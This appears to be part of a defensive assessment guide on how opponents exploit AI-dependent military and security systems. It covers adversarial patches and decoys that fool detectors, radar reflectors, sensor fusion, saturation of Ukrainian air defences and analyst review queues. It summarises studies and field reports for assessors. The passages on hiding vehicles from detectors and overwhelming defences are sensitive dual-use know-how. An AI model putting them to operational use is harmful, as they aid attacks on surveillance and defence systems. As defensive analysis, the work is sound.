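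Finally, the organisation should check whether it can recover from poisoning. Removing the effects of poisoned data from a model's initial training may require retraining it from scratch. A ministry that rents its model cannot do this, so it should find out how long the supplier would need and what its analysts would use in the meantime. An organisation that trains its own models can return to an earlier version if it has kept dated copies of both the model and the data and can work out when the corruption began. If the model draws on a document library, staff need a record of which documents each answer used, so that when they withdraw a false report they can also find the briefings that relied on it.

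## Judging exposure to decoys and disguise

A model trained on clean data can still misread what its sensors show. An opponent can hide a real object so the system misses it, or present a decoy so the system raises a false alarm. An opponent can also disguise a real object so the system detects it but takes it for something harmless, as when an armed boat passes for a fishing boat.

These tricks also differ in whether they work on people. A plywood howitzer looks like a howitzer to both a classifier and the officer who checks the picture, while an adversarial example works only on the model. A pattern printed on the roof of a jeep may hide it from a detector, but a person looking at the same picture sees both the jeep and the odd pattern.

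| Aim | Also works on people | Works only on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a real object | Camouflage net | Pattern that keeps a detector from finding a vehicle |
| Present a false object | Dummy gun, mannequin, false radio transmitter | Pattern in which a detector finds a vehicle that isn't there |
| Disguise a real object | Armed boat fitted out as a fishing boat | Pattern that makes a detector label an armed boat as a yacht |

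Human review helps against adversarial examples only when the system raises an alarm. If a strange pattern triggers a false alarm, an analyst who opens the picture will see no vehicle and dismiss it in seconds. But when a pattern hides a vehicle, the system raises no alarm, so nobody opens the picture. Staff can catch hidden objects only if they also check a sample of the pictures in which the system found nothing.

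### Hiding from cameras and radar

For the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) drove a Jeep around a remote property with desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They then ran the video through three detectors, each trained on a different collection of overhead pictures. The team designed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors to give the attacker the best possible chance.

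When Zhang and colleagues inserted patches into images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero with all three detectors. Printed patches were much less effective. At a height of about 100 feet, they caused errors such as detecting the Jeep as two separate objects in some frames. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. Zhang and colleagues estimate that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft would take a patch at least the size of a football field, which is too large for anything that moves.

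They also argue that video favours the defender. Suppose a patch works in 99 per cent of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector still identifies the vehicle correctly once every 3.3 seconds on average, and software can build a track from that. This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. But successive frames are nearly identical, so the correct detections would probably come in clusters, and the long gaps between clusters would make the track worse even if the average rate were the same.

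The radar test was a simulation. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from radar echoes collected along a flight path, and a corner reflector is a small metal shape that appears in the picture as a bright spot. The team trained a model to find and identify ten types of military vehicle, and gave it a combined score from 0 to 100 for both tasks. The model scored 57 on ordinary pictures and 32 when a simulated reflector was added to each vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random had no measurable effect. After the team retrained the model on pictures with reflectors, its score on them rose to 56.

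Retraining thus removed nearly all of the benefit, at least for one size of reflector in one position. Zhang and colleagues did not test larger reflectors, which they expect could obscure a scene completely. They consider reflectors a poor way to hide anyway, because bright spots attract attention and may prompt the defender to send a camera.

In the team's audio tests, crude methods also reduced accuracy more than a sophisticated one did. A speaker-recognition system correctly identified 82 per cent of unaltered clips. Its accuracy fell to 70 per cent with an adversarial method, 56 per cent with added static and 32 per cent with a lower sampling rate. The comparison is a little unfair because the adversarial method targets transcription rather than speaker recognition, but it still supports the study's broader point that an opponent often has cheaper and more effective options than an adversarial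 attack.

The 100-foot figure comes from a 2022 study, and both detectors and attacks have changed since then. None of the three detectors had a category for jeeps, and one often labeled the Jeep a building. The study illustrates the outdoor result with single frames and gives no detection rates. The patch works only if the camera can resolve its pattern. A sharper camera or a larger patch would change the height at which that is possible, so this requirement is a better guide than the height.

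More importantly, the team studied only hiding and left decoys to future work, so its conclusion, that adversarial attacks pose less risk than academic research implies, does not cover dummy guns. Zhang and colleagues note only that false alarms from such decoys could overwhelm staff until they have to ignore the AI, and that the decoys would also supply examples for retraining it.

Newer work has not settled how patches perform outdoors. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) gives results for printed patches seen from about 40 and 60 metres (130 and 200 feet). The detector's confidence score for cars fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of normal. These results seem to contradict RAND's, but the patches and cameras differed, and a detector can still detect a car with lower confidence. Woo and Lee credit their table of outdoor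 results to a 2022 paper, so the figures are about as old as RAND's. They cover three cars and one older detector, and the attacker knew the detection model.

The patch placement that did best in the paper's computer tests did worse outdoors, so a supplier's digital tests may rank the threats in the wrong order. Part of the damage in the computer tests also didn't depend on the pattern's design. On a score of 0 to 100 for finding cars, the detector fell from 56 to 6 with a designed pattern on the roof, but a random pattern also lowered it to 20. The outdoor results include no comparison with a random pattern.

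Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested patches by inserting them into shore-camera pictures of boats. The patches hid the boat in 18 to 29 per cent of attempts when the attacker knew the detector or its family, and in 5 to 8 per cent when the attacker had worked with a different kind of detector. Each rate is based on fewer than 40 pictures. In 420 attempts, no patch made the detector label a hostile boat as harmless.

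Comparing camera and radar detections can expose a patch that hides a boat from the camera, because the boat still appears on radar and the mismatch can trigger an alarm. This check doesn't help against a boat that really looks like a fishing vessel, because it appears on both sensors. According to Reifschneider, Houthi forces in the Red Sea have attacked with converted fishing boats, and some of their boats have carried dummies that could pass for a crew.

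### Dummies in Ukraine

In November 2026 the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published footage of roadside positions in Russian-occupied territory. According to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026), the footage shows mannequins dressed in military gear to look like the mobile teams that shoot down drones. The channel's analysts said the decoys were "likely" an attempt to counter drones that find and attack targets by themselves. The Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) stated this purpose as fact in its headline.

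Nobody reported how a drone responded to the mannequins. Geekweek's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony*, a Polish article on the same footage, suggests that the dummies could also exaggerate the number of troops, take up Ukrainian commanders' time, or lead attackers to reveal their positions. It adds that reports of similar mannequins go back to 2024.

The AI explanation is plausible because drones with AI exist. In an October 2026 interview, the Ukrainian site LB.ua reported that both sides use them. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have described one that can pick out a target, lock on to it and fly to it with or without a pilot. After a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had selected its own target. A mannequin could in principle deceive such a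 drone, but the footage doesn't show whether any drone of this kind flew over these roads.

Most other recent accounts concern human operators. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* reports that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found a dummy launcher in plain view. According to the brigade, Russian forces put dummies close to well-hidden real weapons. After the real weapon fires, drone operators search for it, find the dummy and may stop looking. The brigade's spokesman described the same trick with a wrecked tank as the decoy and a working tank sheltered nearby. An automated search that stops after one confident match would have the same weakness, but that is an inference from human behavior.

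The Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (August 2026) describes drone operators picking out two real targets on a screen crowded with heat sources, plywood dummies and false transmitters. A soldier told the Russian state broadcaster Vesti (August 2026) that his unit sets up false positions and headquarters near a radar station to confuse Ukrainian drones. Neither account includes a measurement or mentions AI.

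| Case | What someone saw | What someone inferred | Evidence about a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake radio call near Pokrovsk, January 2025 | Two soldiers came out to check a trench | They were reacting to the call | None, since people reacted |
| Chinese exercise at Zhurihe, described in 2025 | One side fired on dummy guns | The dummies misled its AI-assisted targeting | The winning commander's explanation |
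| Roadside mannequins, November 2026 | Mannequins in military gear | Their makers were probably aiming at AI drones | None |
| Dummy launcher, December 2026 | A dummy in plain view | It was there to draw attention from real weapons | None, since people operated the drones |

These reports probably give a distorted picture of how well decoys work. Ukrainian soldiers could film the dummy launcher because they had recognised it. When a decoy succeeds, the other side may record it as a destroyed gun, and the side that built it has reasons either to boast or to keep quiet. An assessor can therefore use such footage to learn which decoys an opponent builds, but not how often they work.

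Maurin, the decoy maker, thinks a decoy that copies a real signature might deceive an automated classifier the first time the classifier processes it. He expects the classifier to recognise such decoys once engineers have trained it on confirmed fakes. He argues that even a decoy the system rejects uses up analysts' attention or computing capacity. He calls both effects hypotheses and has not observed a decoy deceiving a classifier.

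RAND's radar result fits the idea of a brief advantage, although it came from a simulation of hiding. The claim about wasted capacity is less convincing for machines than for people. A computer can usually reject one more object with almost no extra computation, so a decoy that never reaches an analyst gains its owner little. Decoys that draw interceptor missiles gain more, because the defender uses up an expensive missile with each mistake.

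Decoys are also starting to imitate radio signals as well as appearance. *Mockingbird vs. Russian Intelligence* (Safronov, 2026) reports that the Estonian company Clarum Electronic Systems has presented a device that imitates the radio signals of the American HIMARS rocket launcher. The company's announcement includes no test against an opponent's sensors. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the US Army's new concept of operations.

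### How decoys dilute the flags

Even a mediocre decoy can do damage if there are enough copies of it. Take an invented detector that searches an area containing 100 real vehicles. It flags 90 of them, along with 10 background objects such as sheds and tractors. It also flags 60 per cent of any decoys. The number of flags with D decoys is 90 + 10 + 0.6D, so

share of flags that are real = 90 / (100 + 0.6D)

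| Decoys | Real vehicles flagged | Decoys flagged | Background objects flagged | All flags | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 60 | 10 | 160 | 56% |
| 400 | 90 | 240 | 10 | 340 | 26% |

At about 133 decoys, half of the detector's flags are false. It still finds 90 per cent of the real vehicles and rejects 40 per cent of the decoys, but the opponent controls the mix of decoys and real vehicles.

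Even if a supplier quotes an accurate miss rate, the buyer therefore learns little from it about how many flags are false. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a comparison of drone detectors, uses both the false negative rate, which is the share of real targets that the detector misses, and the false discovery rate, which is the share of its detections that are false. In the example, the false negative rate stays at 10 per cent while the false discovery rate rises from 10 to 44 and then 74 per cent. A false discovery rate from a test without decoys does not apply to an area full of them.

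The buyer needs to know how often the detector flags the kinds of decoy the opponent owns, and roughly how many decoys the opponent could set out. If the flag rate were 10 per cent instead of 60 per cent, 400 decoys would add only 40 flags, and 64 per cent of all flags would mark real targets. Captured decoys are valuable because they can be used to measure this rate and to retrain the detector to reduce it.

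### Combining sensors

A decoy that looks real to a camera may be cold, silent or transparent to radar. Sensor fusion, which combines reports from different kinds of sensor, can expose such a decoy. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a printed patch over a valuable target, which would not affect a radar or a system that listens for radio signals.

Suppose the invented force adds a thermal camera and keeps only the flags that the camera confirms. With 400 decoys in the area, the camera confirms 81 of the 90 flagged real vehicles, 60 of the 240 flagged decoys and 2 of the 10 flagged background objects. Of the 143 remaining flags, 57 per cent are real, about the same as with 100 decoys and no thermal camera. However, the force misses nine more vehicles, and it needs the camera and time to use it.

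If the opponent then puts heaters in the decoys and the thermal camera confirms 192 of them, only 29 per cent of the remaining flags are real. The force still misses the nine extra vehicles and has gained almost nothing. But heaters cost the opponent money and need fuel or batteries, so some decoys may no longer be worth building.

The rule for combining sensor reports matters as much as the sensors. A majority vote is the simplest rule, but Zhang and colleagues warn that several sensors can fail at once. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Arizona in 2018. Two of the car's three kinds of sensor failed to identify her correctly. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its label for her at least six times, discarding the record of her movement each time, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's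 path.

The crash is only indirect evidence against voting, because Uber's software seems to have relied on whichever sensor had the latest detection. But it supports the alternative Zhang and colleagues prefer, which is to keep a continuous record of each object and match new reports to it even when the label changes. Uber later changed its software to retain earlier positions, and investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision.

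Agreement between sensors is also weak evidence when one cause can mislead them all. In *When Weak Reports Matter*, a 2026 study of drone tracking, several radio receivers picked up signals that had bounced off the same wall, and all indicated a drone where there was none. When the researchers removed the reflections, all 25 false detections in that test disappeared, and correct detections rose from 24 to 32 out of 40. An assessor should ask what could make two sensors wrong at the same time, and whether the opponent could cause that with a single decoy.

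A cheaper form of fusion uses one camera. Zhang and colleagues suggest enlarging and shrinking each picture, running separate models on the different versions, and sending the picture to a person when the models disagree. A patch that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them. This method needs more computing and some analysts' time, and it doesn't help detect an ordinary dummy, which looks like a gun at every scale.

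### Watching for longer

Observing an object over time can reveal decoys and disguises that a single picture can't. A real howitzer fires, moves and needs ammunition, while a plywood one sits still unless somebody moves it. For a boat that looks harmless, Reifschneider proposes comparing the vessel type reported by the camera with how the boat moves on radar. An opponent who repaints a hull would also have to make the boat move like the vessel it imitates to pass this check.

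The check measures the boat's speed and its closing rate, or how fast the distance to the protected site shrinks. A leisure boat that passes a port at 20 knots has a much lower closing rate than one that heads straight for it. Reifschneider used records of ordinary traffic to set the cutoffs for leisure boats at 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate. He then took recorded approaches by harmless boats and replaced the end of each with a simulated attack.

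When boats labelled as leisure craft attacked directly at 15 to 20 knots from within four nautical miles, the closing-rate check flagged 94 to 95 per cent of them. The speed check flagged about 12 per cent, and it would have raised most of those flags even without an attack. When boats began their attack run six or twelve miles out, the warning time was 15 to 21 minutes. For attacks at 30 knots from within four miles, it was typically two minutes or less.

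A boat that approaches slowly and indirectly can stay below both cutoffs. If it never exceeds the closing-rate limit, it needs at least 31 minutes to arrive from six miles, which gives patrols longer to notice it by other means. But if it turns towards the site at the last moment, the check itself may give less than a minute's warning.

The two checks together also raised false alarms, flagging 4.9 per cent of harmless encounters overall and 12.3 per cent of those with leisure boats. At that rate, a port approached by 200 leisure boats on a summer day would have about 25 false alarms, and on almost every such day there would be no attack. With so many innocent crews flagged, it would be tolerable for a flag to trigger a radio call or a patrol boat, but not gunfire.

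The camera's label added little for leisure boats. When Reifschneider used the same cutoffs for every type of vessel, detection of the 15- and 20-knot attacks fell by only three to five percentage points. This is encouraging for an AI-dependent defender, because most of the protection came from a simple measurement that doesn't depend on the classifier. However, the results come from a simulation that used tracks from ships' position broadcasts, not radar. Reifschneider also assumed that the system had already matched each track to the right boat on camera.

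On land, the main drawbacks of watching a suspected target are delay and tied-up sensors. A drone that circles one suspected gun for an hour is not searching for others, and a real gun may leave before the hour is up. Keeping a real gun still under a net makes it look more like a dummy, so a rule that dismisses motionless objects would give the opponent a new way to hide.

### Asking a person

Human review helps most when the decoy is an adversarial example or a clumsy dummy, and less when it is good enough to deceive an officer. The time it takes grows with the number of flags. If each flag takes five minutes to review, the invented force needs about 8 hours of analysts' time without decoys and 28 hours with 400 of them. Confirming flags with the thermal camera first would reduce the 28 hours to 12, unless the decoys had heaters.

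The order in which people see the flags can matter more than their number. *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* (2026) compared methods for finding seven small landmines in drone images, with a simulated reviewer checking each method's candidates in turn. The best method found all seven in 9 checks. Two others needed 22 and 38, and the worst kind needed thousands, even though it had found several of the mines early. Seven mines in one case study are too few to rank the methods in general, and no opponent had planted decoys among them. But because the results varied so widely, a buyer should ask how many candidates a person must check to find every real target.

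Reviewers also need information that the detector didn't have. If the system shows an analyst only the same picture, labeled "howitzer" with a high score, automation bias makes agreement likely, and the picture may not show whether the object is plywood or steel. A view from another angle, an earlier picture of the same field or a record of vehicle tracks leading to the position can give the analyst a reason to disagree.

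An organisation can measure all this in an exercise. One team sets out real vehicles and copies of the opponent's decoys without telling the analysts what is where. The assessor records how many real vehicles and how many decoys pass each step (the detector's flag, the second sensor, the track and the human decision) and how many minutes each step takes. Some vehicles should be well hidden, and the analysts should spend part of their time on images in which the detector flagged nothing. Otherwise the exercise will measure only how the organisation handles decoys.

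## Judging exposure to saturation

Saturation means presenting more targets, alerts or signals than the other side can process or answer. It can work without deceiving anybody, because every check that exposes a decoy takes time and an opponent can use up that time, so a staff that recognises every decoy still fails if it is busy with decoys when the real missile lands.

An assessor therefore looks for whatever will run out first. Several things have run short in Ukraine, which Russia attacks with drones and missiles every day. The German political foundation KAS reports that Ukraine stopped only 17 per cent of ballistic missiles in April 2026, down from an average of 37 per cent in the first quarter. It says the likely cause is a shortage of American Patriot PAC-3 interceptors after their heavy use in the Iran conflict.

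Shooting down drones also wears out aircraft. Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026) summarises a Royal United Services Institute study by Justin Bronk, according to which Ukraine's Western fighter jets have destroyed well over 2,500 drones. F-16 pilots use cannon and cheap rockets to save missiles, but each flight uses up part of the aircraft's limited life. Bronk considers the flying hours unsustainable.

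A defender can also lose communications. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that restrictions on American satellite services exposed Ukraine's reliance on them. Restricting a service differs from saturating it, but the result for the defender is similar. Computing power may be another weak point, and Chinese military writers have proposed tying it up with electromagnetic noise. However, public explanations for Ukraine's difficulties usually involve fast drones and scarce missiles, not overloaded computers.

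### Why automation moves the shortage

A defence can work only as fast as its slowest step. In a hypothetical command post, sensors can follow 300 objects an hour, software can classify 5,000, officers can approve 120 interceptions and crews can launch 150 interceptors. The post can answer only 120 targets an hour because the officers' approval is the slowest step.

If software takes over the approvals and handles 5,000 an hour, the post can answer 150 targets an hour, because the launch crews are now the limit. The software is about 40 times as fast as the officers, but the post can answer only 25 per cent more targets. If the post then doubles its launch crews, the sensors limit it to 300 an hour. A supplier who quotes the speed of one step tells the buyer little about how many targets the whole defence can answer.

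Ukraine's F-16 pilots had the same problem without any new software, because they saved missiles by using up flying hours. Automation can also increase the work at a later step. A classifier that lets a staff watch 300 cameras instead of 30 may send the same reviewers ten times as many alerts.

### What an interception costs

Most of the drones in this campaign are Shaheds, long-range attack drones of Iranian design that Russia now builds under the name Geran. Russia sends them with two cheaper types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Maurin describes these as unarmed decoys that look much like a Shahed on radar and cost less than $10,000.

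UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* (December 2026) compares a $5 million PAC-3 missile with a $100,000 Shahed. Interceptor drones are the cheap alternative to the PAC-3. A typical model, the Sting, costs about $2,300, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (August 2026). With one interceptor per target, the exchange ratios are as follows:

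| Defender uses | Against a $100,000 Shahed | Against a $10,000 decoy |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 missile, $5 million | 50 | 500 |
| Sting interceptor drone, $2,300 | 0.023 | 0.23 |

Interceptors miss, so the cost of defense depends on how many are used per target. A defender could use 43 Stings on one Shahed before spending more than the attacker did, but only four on a decoy. These prices leave out radars, crews and training, as well as the attacker's launch sites and factories.

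Decoys make expensive interceptors a much worse option. Suppose Russia sends 50 Shaheds and 50 decoys, at a total cost of $5.5 million. A defender that fires one PAC-3 at each spends $500 million, about 91 times what Russia spent. A defender that fires one Sting at each spends $230,000, about 4% of what Russia spent. Telling decoys from armed drones therefore matters much more to a defender with only expensive missiles than to one with enough Stings to shoot at everything.

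Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of Russia's swarms. Official figures for October 2026 allow a rough check. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds and 4,455 drones in a group that combines propeller-driven Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* gives 4,859 Shaheds destroyed, jets included. Subtracting the jets leaves about 2,170 propeller-driven Shaheds, so the combined group included about 2,280 Gerberas and Parodiyas. These two types made up about 32 per cent of the 7,143 drones in the Ministry's two groups.

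The share of actual decoys may be lower, because the ministry classes the Gerbera as an attack drone. The figure also counts only drones that were shot down. But it suggests that about a third of the drones intercepted in this group were of the two cheapest types.

The exchange ratio helps show which side will run out of money first, but it isn't enough to decide whether to fire. A $5 million missile that saves a $50 million transformer is a good purchase, unless a ballistic missile arrives an hour later and the launcher is empty. When an interceptor is scarce, the assessor should ask what else it could have stopped. Ukraine also tries to avoid exchanges at the ratio of 50. According to the RUSI study, Ukraine's first line against drones is now a dense network of cheap short-range weapons operated by dispersed teams.

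### How the attacks changed in 2026

Large swarms were the main problem in 2025. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, quotes a KAS review that counted 15 nights with more than 500 drones that year. Ukraine's interception rate for long-range drones fell from 98 per cent in February to as low as 80 per cent in October.

Interceptor drones then improved the defence. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones in May 2026, but interception rates peaked at around 95 per cent. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, count 2,500 launches in the week of 11 to 17 May. They report that Ukrainian interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types by that month.

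Russia responded with faster drones. Harasym and colleagues put the number of jet-powered drones at around 350 in June and 1,500 in July. The older Geran-2 flies at up to 185 kilometres an hour, while the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 can reach 500 and 600. The jet-powered models cost more to build, and total launches fell below 6,000 in June and below 5,000 in July.

Russia also spread its launches over the day. Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes large-scale attack with jet-powered drones* reports that 76 jet-powered drones arrived between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on 18 August, about seven an hour. Ukraine stopped 70 of them, but Kyiv still had at least nine air-raid alerts. Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026) reports that shops in the capital were closing several times a day. Small groups of drones can therefore repeatedly interrupt a city's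 working day, even if most are stopped.

Large raids continued alongside smaller, faster ones, so the change was less tidy than "from swarms to small groups" suggests. Quwa, a defence news site, reports more than 550 drones over 28 and 29 August, in attacks that lasted over 28 hours. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), an anonymous compilation of Ukrainian Air Force data, lists between 96 and 707 drones in the night attacks of November. Vivdych (2026), in *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*, reports 77 drones on the night before 2 December, 52 of them jets.

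| Period | What the figures cover | Propeller drones stopped | Jets stopped | All stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 6,473 Shaheds, without decoys | 89% | 66% | 75% |
| November 2026 | 6,421 drones in night attacks, with some decoys | 89% | 73% | 82% |
| Last full week of November 2026 | Jets and other drones | 91% | 77% | not given |

The first row comes from the Armed Forces of Ukraine, the second from Owl Insight's counts, and the third from Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. The rows count different things, which may explain part of the apparent improvement against jets. All of the figures come from the defending side, which has reasons to report success. Within each row, though, a larger share of jets than of other drones got through. In the last week of November, 255 jets and about 70 other drones got through, so jets made up 78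 per cent of the total.

The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of drones. An Air Force spokesman quoted in Ukrinform's *Росія запускає до 200 ударних дронів щоночі та понад 100 вдень* (November 2026) said that jets make up as much as 95 per cent of the drones on some days, while ordinary Shaheds make up as much as 90 per cent on others. A defender who can't predict the mix has to keep enough fast and slow interceptors ready for either case. The slow ones are of little use on days when most of the drones are jets, so adding the two stocks together would overstate the defence.

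### Less time for each drone

A drone's speed affects which resource the defender runs out of. UNITED24 Media describes a type of ground radar used by Ukraine that tracks targets up to about 35 kilometres away. At top speed, a Geran-2 covers that distance in about 11 minutes, a Geran-4 in just over four and a Geran-5 in three and a half.

Suppose one interception attempt takes three minutes and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The defence can then make three attempts at a Geran-2 and one at a Geran-4.

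Chance of stopping a Geran-2 = 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94 per cent

Chance of stopping a Geran-4 = 60 per cent

About six of 100 slow drones get through, and the defence uses about 156 interceptors. When 50 fast drones attack, 20 get through and the defence uses only 50 interceptors. The smaller raid does more than three times the damage, while most of the interceptors are never launched. A larger stock would not help unless crews launched several interceptors at each drone at once. Launching two at once would raise the chance of stopping each fast drone to 84 per cent if the interceptors' failures were independent, so eight drones would get through.

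The example makes the defence look stronger than it is because it assumes that interceptors hit fast drones as easily as slow ones. A Sting can't catch a jet-powered drone at full speed, and if a drone gets through because it outruns every interceptor, the defence has not been saturated. Ukraine therefore struggles against jet-powered drones because it lacks suitable weapons as well as time.

New interceptors may solve the second problem. Ukraine put a jet-powered model, the Alexa Spatium, into service in August 2026. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, says in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 21, 2026* (2026) that an effective interceptor of this kind could reduce the need for missiles. An engineer on another Ukrainian programme told the Kyiv Independent that his faster prototypes cost little more than current models. If he is right, the exchange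 ratio would stay in Ukraine's favour, but crews would still have only a few minutes to react.

### How much of this defence is AI

Most of it appears to depend on people and conventional machines. The Ministry of Defence attributes its October interceptions to aircraft, surface-to-air missiles, mobile teams, drone operators and electronic warfare.

| Part of the defence | What the public accounts indicate about AI |
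|---|---|
| Ground and airborne radar | They describe range and coverage, not AI |
| Mobile teams with guns | People aim and fire, with some automated systems arriving |
| Fighters, helicopters and armed propeller aircraft | Pilots find and engage the target, and F-16 pilots have to get close enough to see it |
| Electronic warfare | It needs no AI to jam a signal |
| Ordinary interceptor drones | An operator flies them by video |
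| Newest interceptor drones and turrets | Partly automated, with little detail about how |

The automated part is probably still small. The ministry credits automated turrets in privately run air defence units with more than 60 targets, while Ukraine's defences as a whole destroyed more than 8,000 drones and missiles in October alone. "Automated" doesn't necessarily mean AI, since a turret can follow fixed rules. Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones* reports that a Ukrainian company has combat-tested an interceptor that automates 95 per cent of the interception cycle. It is unclear whether that figure refers to steps or time, and whether the remaining 5 per cent includes the decision to attack.

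The lower interception rates of summer 2026 are therefore poor evidence that saturation defeats AI. To attribute them to an AI system, an investigator would need the system's records, showing, for example, that tracks were queued for the classifier while crews and interceptors were idle. Nobody has published such records for this campaign.

Faster targets may change this by making the defence more dependent on AI. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, Oleksii Kolesnyk of Reactive Drones says that against a target flying at 500 to 700 kilometres an hour, a delay of several dozen seconds may make interception impossible. He expects command systems will have to classify targets automatically. As a drone maker, he has an interest in that conclusion, but the radar arithmetic supports his point about time. Automatic classification would not require automatic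 engagement, which gives up more human control.

### A review queue

The same problem affects any staff that checks a machine's alerts. Suppose six analysts each take three minutes per alert, so together they clear 120 an hour. An opponent adds 40 false alerts an hour to the usual 120, which include eight real ones. For a flood that lasts t hours,

alerts waiting = (160 − 120) × t

delay in hours = alerts waiting / 120

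After three hours, 120 alerts are waiting, and a new one waits an hour before anyone opens it. If the target of an alert leaves within 30 minutes, the analysts will be too late for every alert that arrives after the first hour and a half. They still work at full speed and may eventually open every alert, so a count of cleared alerts would look very good despite the delay.

The queue also remains after the flood ends. If the inflow drops to 100 an hour, the analysts reduce the queue by only 20 an hour, so they need six hours to clear the 120 items waiting. If the opponent sends another three-hour flood before then, it adds to the items still in the queue. This is one reason attacks spread over the day can be harder to absorb than one large raid at night, even if the daily total is the same.

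*Dropping alerts* lets the analysts open the rest promptly. If they discard 40 of the 160 at random each hour, they lose two of the eight real ones on average, whereas working through the whole queue from the oldest alert eventually makes all eight late. Opening the newest alerts first has almost the same effect as random dropping and is easy to arrange.

*Ranking by machine* does better if the ranking is good. If 95 per cent of the real alerts are among the 120 that the model ranks highest, the analysts miss 0.4 an hour instead of two. But the opponent may have designed the false alerts to look convincing. In the worst case, they all outrank the real ones and the analysts see none of the eight. As with decoys, the assessor needs test results for the kinds of false alert the opponent can produce.

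*Approval by machine* lets software settle the easiest cases alone. Suppose it settles 60 alerts an hour and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, or 1.2 an hour. The analysts then have 100 alerts left and time for 20 more, so they can check a random third of those the software settled. They would catch about a third of its errors and, more usefully, notice if the error rate started to climb. Whether 1.2 errors an hour is acceptable depends on what approval does, since wrongly firing at an aircraft is far more serious than wrongly closing a duplicate report.

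*Reducing the inflow* means fewer alerts reach the analysts. If several sensors report the same object, merging their reports might cut 160 alerts to 100 without losing any objects, provided the software merges only true duplicates. Raising the alert threshold also reduces the inflow, but the system then misses more real targets. An online service can limit how much each user sends, but an air force has to strike launch sites or factories, and the benefit may not last. KAS credits Ukrainian strikes on factories and suppliers with restricting Russian drone production in 2025, when launches declined steadily from August. By May 2026, however, Russia was launching nearly 7,500 drones a month.

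Hiring two more analysts would raise capacity to 160 an hour, which would stop the queue from growing but would not shorten it until arrivals slowed.

Analysts may also adapt without telling anyone. If the six of them cut their time on each alert from three minutes to two and a quarter, they clear 160 an hour and no queue forms. They have probably saved the time by accepting more of the machine's labels, which is automation bias under pressure. Queue length won't show this, so the assessor should also record the minutes spent on each alert and how often analysts overrule the machine. If both fall during a flood, the staff is overloaded even without a queue.

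### A flood of uploads

A civilian example comes from March 2019, when a gunman murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack on Facebook. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019), Facebook said it removed more than 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. Software blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload. The remaining copies, roughly 300,000, appeared on the site before the company removed them.

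The software thus stopped about 80 per cent of the copies that Facebook found, and a lower share of all copies if Facebook missed some. The remaining 300,000 videos were far too many for people to check one at a time. At the invented analysts' pace of 20 an hour, checking them in a day would take 625 reviewers around the clock. Some users made the work harder by editing the video, and Facebook counted more than 800 visibly different versions.

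Volume caused only part of the failure. Facebook's AI had not flagged the original live stream, which the company attributed to a lack of similar examples in its training data. That miss was an ordinary false negative and would have happened without a flood.

Dwoskin and Timberg (2019) reported in the Washington Post that copies of the same video were arriving on YouTube as often as once a second. The company stopped waiting for human reviewers and let software remove what it flagged, accepting that some harmless videos would be removed too. It also switched off some search functions to make the remaining copies harder to find. YouTube could restore a wrongly removed news clip the next day, but an organisation whose software fires weapons or cuts off a hospital's network can't undo a mistake that way. It should try merging, limiting or even dropping alerts before it lets software act on them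 without human approval.

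## Judging exposure to spoofed signals and instructions

Spoofing works on any receiver that accepts a message without proof of who sent it. Civilian navigation satellites have usually broadcast unencrypted, unsigned signals, so an ordinary ship's receiver may follow a stronger false signal from a transmitter on the coast. Spoofing is harder for the crew to notice than jamming, because the receiver still shows a position, which may look as good as the true one.

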